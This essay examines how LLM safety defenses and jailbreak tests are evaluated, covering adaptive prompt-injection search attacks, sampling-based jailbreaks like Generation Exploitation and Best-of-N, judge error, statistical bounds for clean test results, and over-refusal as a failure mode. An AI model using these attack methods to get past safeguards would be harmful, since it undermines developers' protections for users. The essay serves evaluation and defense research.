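People who build a defense usually train a filter on known attacks, tune a prompt against them, or keep adjusting the defense until the attacks stop working. If they then test it on the same attacks or similar ones, a good score mainly shows that they fitted the defense to those attacks. This is a smaller problem elsewhere in machine learning, where usually nobody is searching for a model's errors. A program that identifies 95% of bird species is useful to a birdwatcher even though it misses the other 5%. Attackers, however, search for the cases a defense misses, and once they find one they can keep using it.

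Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack a tester proposes, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. System A would be an example if its developer had merely trained it on the 100 public prompts.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest evidence that this happens in practice. The stock injection never succeeded against it, with any of the defenses or with none, so even the undefended model would have earned a perfect score on that test. Yet the search broke the undefended model 75% of the time. By Kaur's formula, a clean result from the stock injection is uninformative here.

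Nasr and colleagues' comparison mixes the effect of adapting with the effect of trying more often. The stock injection was one fixed text, while the search could send 800 queries, so part of the rise must come from the extra attempts. Running a fixed list of 800 varied attacks against the same defenses would have shown how large that part is. But adaptation clearly contributed too. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model's early attempts all failed, then a handful partly worked, and it refined those into an attack that closely fitted the defense's mechanism. A tester who had stopped after the early rounds would have reported a strong defense. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, shows signs of a similar pattern. Its attacking models succeeded 0 to 1% of the time when only their opening turn counted, before they had seen any response to adapt to.

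Static tests still have a use. Tramèr and colleagues recommend them as a sanity check, since a defense that fails against old attacks needs no further study, but they would move the results to an appendix and judge the defense on attacks designed for it. When testers have several such attacks, Athalye and colleagues would count each case as broken if any one attack breaks it. In the notation for attack success rates, with *Jₐ*(*i*) as the verdict on attack *a* against goal *i*, the figure to report is

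(1/*n*) × Σ maxₐ *Jₐ*(*i*)

and not the average for the best single attack. If two attacks each break a different half of the goals, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets everything.

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, write that standardized attacks such as AutoAttack have largely made tests of image classifiers reliable, but that jailbreak testing has no equivalent. Tramèr and colleagues found AutoAttack less reliable. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they tested, and on two of those it succeeded only partially, while their hand-built attacks broke the defense completely. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask people who design a defense to spend some time attacking it by hand, since they know best where it is weak, and to release it in a form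 that others can easily attack.

### Whether the attacker should know the defense

Adaptive testing assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. A leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key, and outsiders can often infer the design by probing. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues wrote that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send it queries.

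Companies can object that their filters are secret, so a test with full knowledge exaggerates what an attacker could do today. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference for MELON by attacking it both ways on Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with access to its paper and implementation.

Secrecy therefore provided 19 points of protection, but the defense had mostly failed even before attackers knew the secret. The human contestants succeeded without being told which model they faced or whether it had a defense, although Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red teams the full details. A developer who wants credit for secrecy could report results with and without it, as in the MELON test, to show how much protection a leak would remove.

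### What a break costs

Nasr and colleagues say they give the attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. This is the study's most debatable assumption, and security researchers have long made it. They accept that the amount of computing an attack needs can protect a system, since ciphers depend on it, but breaking a good cipher takes more computing than anyone has. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day doesn't offer that kind of security. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that an image classifier is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

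This leaves out half of the safety margin calculation, which is how much time the attacker has. A defense that raises the time needed for an attack from one hour to a hundred would protect a system against an amateur with three hours. Account bans could also stop an attacker long before the 800th query, but they help less against prompt injection, because an attacker may be able to rehearse on a private copy of a similar agent and then send the victim a single message.

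The study gives some evidence of how much effort the attacks took, and most of it is bad for the defenses. On Gemini-2.5 Pro with no defense, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. It needed 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, 20 with MELON, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate PIGuard's effect in particular. Still, almost anyone can run a few dozen automated queries, so the assumption of ample computing power matters little for the successes the search did find.

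People had a harder time with MELON. On the one task where contestants faced it, the defense cut the share of successful submissions against a reasoning version of Gemini-2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. On GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, the rate rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Spotlighting seemed to make Gemini-2.5 Flash more vulnerable, with the rate rising from 28.8% to 43.7%. These figures are a rough guide at best because the contestants differed in skill and spread their effort unevenly. Still, MELON's effect on Gemini-2.5 Pro is large enough to suggest that a defense can fail the team's test and still make attackers work much harder.

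Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a "useful—but limited" component of a broader defense. They leave for future work the question of how much effort a skilled attacker would need to achieve the same results. Their evidence lets a developer claim that a filter reduces casual misuse. To claim that it would stop a determined attacker, the developer would need to measure the effort an attack takes, which the public rankings described later attempt to do.

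The choice of defenses also limits the conclusion. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because an injection can't change a finished plan and the attack would have failed by design in most of their scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks and get less work done, but leaving them out means that the twelve failures cover only attempts to make a model recognize or resist malicious text, not designs that limit what the text can affect. Willison doubts that anyone will soon find a reliable way to make models recognize or resist such text, and he favors a design rule from Meta. Under that rule, an agent working without human supervision may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to act on the outside world.

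## When attack success rates can be compared

Adaptive attackers raised the success rate against some of the twelve defenses from 0% to about 90%, but the two rates measured different things, because the stock attack had one attempt and the search attack had up to 800. Researchers and companies often compare such rates to argue that a model is safer than the last one or that a new attack beats an old one. In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft examined when two attack success rates (ASRs) can support such a conclusion. They reran parts of several well-cited jailbreak studies and found that some prominent comparisons did not support the conclusions drawn from them.

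### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red teams often compare unlike measurements without noticing, and they illustrate the problem with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. To call the new treatment better, doctors must assume that future patients will resemble those in the trial and that three-year survival is a good measure of how well a treatment works. Doctors would reject a trial that compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part.

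An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability α that an attack succeeds, which testers can't observe directly. Two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures the probability it is supposed to measure. Batalis (2026) makes a similar distinction in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, where she recommends asking what an experiment measured and which claims that measurement supports.

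To pin down α, Chouldechova and colleagues use a probabilistic threat model with three parts, (*s*, 𝒟, 𝒞):

- *s* is the success criterion, a rule that defines which answers to a harmful request count as failures of the system.
- 𝒟 is the distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests that attackers might make and how common each is.
- 𝒞 is the conditions, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts.

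α is then the probability that an attacker working under 𝒞, with a goal drawn from 𝒟, gets an answer that *s* counts as a failure. In an actual test, a judge *J* stands in for *s*, and a finite list of prompts stands in for 𝒟. Either substitute can be poor, and the definition itself can be poor too. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts every answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful. Testers could apply this rule without a single error and learn nothing about safety.

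### One success in 392 attempts

In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that leaves the harmful request unchanged but varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as temperature. They compared it with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

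The success rates for GCG and Generation Exploitation were counted under different rules. For each request, GCG searched for 500 steps and then got one answer from the model. Generation Exploitation got eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this was nearly as generous as counting a success if any of the 392 answers succeeded.

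The effect of extra attempts is easy to derive. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
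| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, the result is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. Even an attack that works once in a thousand attempts would reach 0.32, slightly more than GCG scored with its single answer. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two numbers aren't enough to show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its search worked.

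They also reran the experiment on the same 100 requests to see whether the settings mattered. They collected 49 answers per request under every setting and added two temperatures higher than any in the original study. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting except the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with temperature.

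This can happen because the same average of 0.2 can be spread over the requests in different ways. Suppose that under one setting, 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The rate is then 0.2 whether each request is attempted once or 49 times. Under another setting, every request succeeds one time in five. The rate for a single attempt is again 0.2, but with 49 attempts practically every request succeeds at least once. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 toward the second pattern, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally. On the smaller 7B model, the single-answer rate rose more clearly with temperature, so there the setting did have some effect of its own. The average rate for one attempt is therefore not enough to work out the rate for 50, so a report has to include the number of successes for each request.

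A second replication compared jailbreaks with repeating the plain harmful request. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they gave their baseline, the harmful request without a jailbreak, only one attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, its ASR reached 0.83. The best jailbreak had a reported ASR of 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so these ASRs aren't strictly comparable either. But a jailbreak that doesn't clearly beat repeating the request is hardly an advance, and Chouldechova and colleagues want new attacks compared with this baseline.

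Either counting rule can be appropriate, depending on the attacker. Someone who runs an open model at home can set any temperature and ask 392 times at almost no cost, so a tester concerned with this attacker should count any success. A commercial chatbot user usually can't change the temperature and may lose their account long before the 392nd request. Attackers also have to recognize the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones, which is hard for a novice.

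Attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare when papers use one name for several quantities. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three current definitions of ASR: the average over all attempts, the share of goals on which any of *N* attempts succeeds, and the share on which any of several attack variants succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" could mean either the best attack for each request or the single attack that does best over all requests. Some rates are also measured on the requests used to tune the attack, and others on unseen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't tell which calculation a paper had used, even from its published code.

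### Requests that break no rule

Even when tests count successes the same way, a test measures little if its "harmful" requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues took 16 categories of forbidden use from the policies of companies such as Google and OpenAI, and wrote 160 requests, ten for each category. These requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, when asked plainly and only once. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was 80% or more. Rates this high suggest that either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

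Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one in the adult content category asks for tips on using dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions on adult websites work. Answering either would not break the companies' policies on any reasonable reading. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographics. Answering one of the ten would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

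A common flaw was to ask whether the model could do something forbidden instead of telling it to do so. If the model says yes and asks for details, it has produced no campaign material, but a judge may well record a successful attack. Chu and colleagues had published answers from Llama 3, a later Meta model, as examples. Llama 3 refused the only request that was clearly forbidden.

Chouldechova and colleagues made this classification themselves, and a strict reader could count the seven borderline requests as violations, for a total of eight out of ten. Still, Chu and colleagues had concluded that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often with requests about political activities, at a rate over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban, which is hard to defend if only one request clearly fell under that ban. The 0.83 for plain repetition has the same weakness because it comes from the same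 160 requests. It shows that repetition rivals jailbreaks on this test, but not that Llama 2 gave dangerous help 83% of the time.

If a model fails on 80% of the requests about adult content and 30% of those about crime, the gap may exist because the crime requests are harder to get answered. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The two rates would be comparable if both sets of requests were samples of what users actually ask, since the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

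Ten requests are also too few to estimate the success rate for a whole category precisely. If eight of ten succeed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Running the same ten requests a thousand times would measure precisely how the model handles those ten, but would add almost no information about other requests in the category.

### Refusals and single prompts

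Many tests count any answer to a harmful request as a failure and any refusal as a success. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026), which bases its recommendations on the company's own testing experience, challenges this criterion. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including harm the user never intended, as when someone asks for the right dose of a drug.

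The post's main example is a conversation about suicide. A model that refuses every question on the subject would get a perfect score on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without support. Ryan's news report on the post, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as saying that in such cases "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate questions but withhold the operational details that would enable harm. Testers should therefore measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Otherwise, a developer can reach an ASR of zero by making the model useless. The PIGuard filter had part of this effect, reducing the ordinary work an agent completed by almost half.

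Anthropic also objects to single-prompt tests, because people usually extract harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the company's example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and react to the answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

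This imitates how people misuse chatbots better, but it changes what the rate means. Counting a conversation as a failure if the model fails at any turn applies the same rule that gave Generation Exploitation its 0.89. If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each turn, and the turns are independent, it fails in 18% of ten-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. A company that switched from single prompts to conversations could therefore see its failure rate rise ninefold or more with no change in the model. To compare two models, testers would have to fix the maximum number of turns and use the same simulated user for both. The conversations would still differ, since the simulated user responds to what each model writes. That is acceptable if the threat model is a persistent person who adapts, but testers should then report the simulated user's skill as one of the test conditions.

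According to Business Standard, Anthropic separates tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a change caused it to behave differently. The claim that a new safeguard made a model safer is causal, so supporting it requires running the model with and without the safeguard and keeping everything else the same. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can shift when testers replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones or just reorder the answer options.

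### A judge that errs more on one system

Suppose now that the requests are good and the counting rules match. The judge can still make two equally safe systems look different. It makes two kinds of error, and two rates describe them. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If a single attempt truly succeeds with probability α, the judge flags α × TPR of all answers correctly and (1 − α) × FPR wrongly. The ASR that testers should expect to see is the sum:

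expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate, α, is 0.5. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. At this α, an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6. Combined with the two ASRs, this gives the judge a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

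Two systems might each give 1,000 answers, 500 of them harmful. On the first system's answers, the judge catches 380 harmful ones and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones, for a total of 460 and an ASR of 46%. On the second system's answers, it catches 450 and wrongly flags 150, for a total of 600 and an ASR of 60%. Because the judge is 80% accurate on both systems, a reader could trust these ASRs and wrongly conclude that the second system is much less safe.

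If testers know the error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems, as it should. But the testers need each system's own error rates. If they pooled the data from both systems, the average TPR would be 0.83 and the average FPR 0.23. The correction would then give 0.38 and 0.62, widening the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23. The correction also magnifies chance errors in the ASR, because it divides by a number smaller than one.

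The same equation limits how much a judge can distort a comparison. When two systems have the same true rate, the expected gap between their single-attempt ASRs can't exceed the larger of the difference in TPR and the difference in FPR. In the example, both differences and the gap are 0.14. If human labels show that the judge's error rates differ by no more than ten points between two systems, judge error alone could explain a five-point gap but not a sixty-point one.

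The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The same study noted that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harmful behavior, but rarely made this error with other models. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has similar concerns that automated judges may favor longer answers or models from their own developer, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

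*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured judges' errors on 596 answers that people had already labeled. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general chat models used as judges had a precision between 81% and 94% but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The same answers could therefore make an attack look nearly harmless under one judge and very effective under another. Adding benign framing around an answer, with the harmful text left intact, reversed the chat models' verdicts at least 57% of the time. Much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start.

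The paper recommends that researchers report precision and TPR (which it calls recall) on a labeled sample and correct the ASR for precision. Correcting for precision alone removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. A judge with a precision of 0.9 that catches 6% of harmful answers gives an ASR that is only a fifteenth of the true rate, and multiplying it by 0.9 makes it even less accurate. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. If half of the answers are harmful, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are harmful, as one would hope for a well-protected system, 15% of its flags are correct and the measured ASR is nearly 6%. Researchers therefore can't use precision measured on an easily broken model to correct the ASR of a strong one.

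Repeated attempts make false alarms much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then 50 harmless answers to one request have a 64% chance of producing at least one "success". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar effect with Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt and keeps trying. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision. The paper recommends that testers collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. This should help more when the judge's errors are scattered than when it misjudges every answer of a certain kind. The 0.83 for plain requests to Llama 2 may also be partly due to false alarms, since an automated judge scored text sampled at a temperature of 2.0, which is often garbled.

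### Answers that comply without helping

Some of the most misleading false alarms are answers in which the model goes along with a request but provides nothing useful. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, observed that most jailbreak papers called their attacks highly effective, often with success rates near 100%, and that existing judges rated the attacks much higher than people did. They proposed that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker gets a worse answer than the model could have given.

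The StrongREJECT benchmark pairs a set of forbidden requests with a judge that scores responses on quality as well as compliance. Following instructions that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces, the judge decides whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A vague paragraph that begins by agreeing to help would get a low score, although a search for refusal phrases would count it as a full success.

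The judge is also instructed to choose the higher score when in doubt, which is cautious from a developer's point of view but raises the measured rate. Neither scale directly scores whether an answer is correct, so a detailed and confident set of instructions that wouldn't work could still score well, and a judge needs expert knowledge to recognize the failure. Under a threat model about weapons, an attacker gets real help only if the instructions work.

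Newer judges are better than the early ones but still imperfect. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels on two datasets, using the same underlying model for all six. StrongREJECT and JADES, which don't rely on one overall impression, did well on both datasets. Methods that mainly ask for a single verdict agreed less with people. Plain refusals made judging easier, and the judges' precision dropped considerably on a dataset of ambiguous answers that excluded them. Modern models often give partial or heavily qualified answers, so results on such data are probably a better guide to how judges perform in practice. By contrast, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* concludes that no judging strategy, including a majority vote among several judges, clearly agrees best with people.

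Human labels also have limits. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's accuracy means little until someone has defined what the judge should detect. If two annotators have different ideas of a harmful answer, a judge that agrees with one will disagree with the other, and measuring its accuracy against either annotator's labels won't establish whether it is right.

### What testers should report

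Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing attack success rates. Testers should define what they are measuring, ideally with a threat model like the one above. They should make sure that the two quantities, if known exactly, would support the intended claim. They should check that an answer to each prompt would really break the stated rule, and report the judge's performance on each system and each attack separately. Anthropic's priorities, as Ryan lists them, are similar: define the target before testing, check AI judges against people, and report the statistical uncertainty.

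A standard benchmark would not be enough to make attack success rates comparable, because the same judge can err more on one system than on another. Even careful readers usually can't correct a published comparison later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the records from the original ones weren't detailed enough to reanalyze. If a team saves every prompt, answer, setting and verdict, others can recalculate the rate for one attempt or fifty, or use a different judge. Saving these records takes little effort compared with running the test again, though a company may have to restrict access to records that contain working attacks.

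Human labeling is the most expensive part. To estimate a judge's true positive rate (TPR) to within about eight points when it is near 0.9, testers need around fifty answers that people have labeled harmful, for each system and each attack. A well-protected system may not produce that many. Testers can then still estimate how often the judge raises false alarms, but they can barely estimate how often it misses harmful answers.

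Chouldechova and colleagues don't ask all red teams to do this. They don't think that looking for new kinds of failure can or should always produce a measurement, and a team doing that work doesn't need a success rate.

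## What a test with no failures can prove

A well-protected system may block every attack in a test. The attack success rate is then zero, and the developer would like to conclude that the system is safe. In July 2026, Kaur calculated how strongly a test with no successful attacks supports that conclusion, using eight public test suites as examples. The audit is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Recalculating its formulas and figures revealed no problems except in one table caption and one comparison that is easy to misread.

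### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes all n prompts in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. For 520 prompts with no failures, the exact bound is about 0.57%, or one in 174.

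The 95% confidence level means that a system that fails more than once in 174 requests would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It doesn't mean the system is 95% likely to be below the bound, because that also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test. Even a correct bound can allow many failures. A system that failed once in 174 requests would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million requests like those in the test.

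### How far a clean result should change a belief

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than some alternative, for example that it fails half as often. Call the failure rate of the riskier system *p_u* and that of the safer one *p_s*. The riskier system produces a clean result with probability (1 − *p_u*)ⁿ and the safer one with probability (1 − *p_s*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds that the developer has the riskier system by the ratio of the two:

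[(1 − *p_u*) / (1 − *p_s*)]ⁿ

If a test has 520 prompts and two systems have failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the riskier system passes without a failure 0.54% of the time and the safer one 7.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.073. After a test with no failures, someone who initially thought the tested system was equally likely to be either one should put the chance that it is the riskier one at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the two systems pass 59% and 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. The same person should then go from 50% to 44%, a change that hardly justifies running the test.

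A clean result is strong evidence in the first case, but even the safer system achieves it only about one time in fourteen. A developer whose model fails half as often will usually see a few failures and have to compare counts instead. Kaur estimates that this comparison needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In the 1% case, a clean result and a single failure both favor the safer system. The riskier system should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also better than expected (its ratio is 0.15). Kaur writes that the clean result outweighs the single failure, which is easy to misread as meaning that the two point in opposite directions. At a rate of 0.1%, the riskier system would fail only about once in two such tests, so one failure does count against the system and raises the odds that it is the riskier one by a factor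 of 1.54.

### Where larger test sets stop helping

The formula also gives the number of prompts a developer needs. Let τ be the factor by which a clean result should multiply the odds, and *r* the safer system's failure rate as a fraction of the riskier one's. Then, for small rates,

*n* ≈ −ln τ / (*p_u* (1 − *r*))

With *r* = 0.5, Kaur gets these exact values:

| Failure rate of the riskier system | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut them tenfold | Prompts to cut them a hundredfold |
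|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, the developer needs the column for a hundredfold cut in those odds.

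Each row takes ten times as many prompts as the one above, so any budget runs out at some row. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent trials. Even for the weakest standard, halving the odds, a clean result is then not enough for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit is an assumption. A large company could afford to send millions of prompts, but writing that many truly different ones and judging the answers would be much harder. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would raise about 100 false alarms in 100,000 trials, and a person would have to read them all before anyone could call the result clean.

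The rates at which models help with biological or chemical weapons are largely unmeasured, so nobody knows whether they fall below this boundary. Kaur thinks that if they do, developers should stop enlarging their test sets in that category and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The audit places eight widely used suites against this standard and discusses five of them by name. The last three columns follow from the formulas above:

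| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean result | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure rate | Ratio for 1% against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 0.28 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% | 0.13 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 0.07 |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 0.00003 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to have at least a 95% chance of catching a system that fails 1% of the time. None is large enough to do this for a 0.1% failure rate, which takes about 3,000 prompts. The comparison is generous to XSTest and SafetyBench, at the two ends of the table. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that measure needless refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so we would learn little from a perfect score on either about whether a model gives harmful help. Among the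 five, the largest suite that tries to elicit such help is AdvBench, with 520 prompts. The failure rates in the audit are assumed, so it describes what suites of these sizes could detect, not how safe any model is.

### Trying the red team on a weak system first

A failure rate depends on the attacker as well as on the system. Kaur therefore replaces *p_u* and *p_s* with *q₁* and *q₀*, the chances that a given procedure finds harm in an unsafe and in a safe system. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the odds change by the factor

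[(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)]ⁿ

If *q₁* and *q₀* are equal, this is 1 for every *n*, so even a thousand clean runs are uninformative. A procedure can find harm in a safe system because "safe" here means acceptably safe. *q₀* can be high because the judge flags harmless answers or because the testers count failures too trivial to delay a release.

With invented rates, Kaur shows how much a good red team is worth. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single clean campaign then cuts the odds ninefold, which would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe systems, five clean campaigns in a row provide slightly less evidence than that single one. (The caption of the table with these figures puts the two results two orders of magnitude apart, but they are nearly equal, at 3.17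 and 2.92 bits.)

In this calculation, a trial is a whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has completed one trial. A second trial requires a different attacker who starts over without the first one's notes. A company that counted the hundred prompts as a hundred trials would make its evidence look far stronger than it is.

To learn *q₁*, testers should give the red team a control, a system they know to be weak, before the real target. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their procedure breaks them. Failing to break the control may be the most useful outcome, because the company learns with little effort that the team's clean result on the real target would not be evidence of safety. The stock prompt injection that never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini would have failed this check, since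 a search attack broke the same undefended model 75% of the time.

Breaking the weak control system in a few campaigns doesn't show that *q₁* is high. If a team breaks it in three campaigns out of three, the same reasoning as for the zero-failure bound shows only that *q₁* is above 37%, at 95% confidence. Ten out of ten would raise this lower bound to 74%. If *q₁* were 74%, a clean campaign would cut the odds that the tested system is unsafe only about fourfold, even if the team never broke a safe system.

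A model without safeguards is a poor control. Almost any team can break one, so success there doesn't show that the team would find one obscure flaw in a well-protected product. A better control would be an earlier version of the product with a real jailbreak that the company has since fixed and kept from the team. The rate *q₀* is harder to measure because testers would need a system they already know to be acceptable, but they can assume a high value to avoid overstating their evidence. If the target behaves better when it recognizes a test, the *q₁* measured on the control will be too high.

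### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A clean result on 520 prompts doesn't show how close the model came to failing on each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to recover that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that one answer shows the harmful behavior, which may be one in a million even if testers never see it happen. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to predict the risk of the worst query in a much larger set.

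They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and rank the queries. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that near the top

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The worst of *n* queries should have a share of about 1/*n*, which gives a predicted score of −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, justifies this method. The highest values in a large sample tend toward one of three distributions, and one of them, the Gumbel, produces this straight line.

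Suppose the worst query in 100 produces harm with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line holds, it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst query in 10,000 should produce harm about once in 500 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no harm.

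Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

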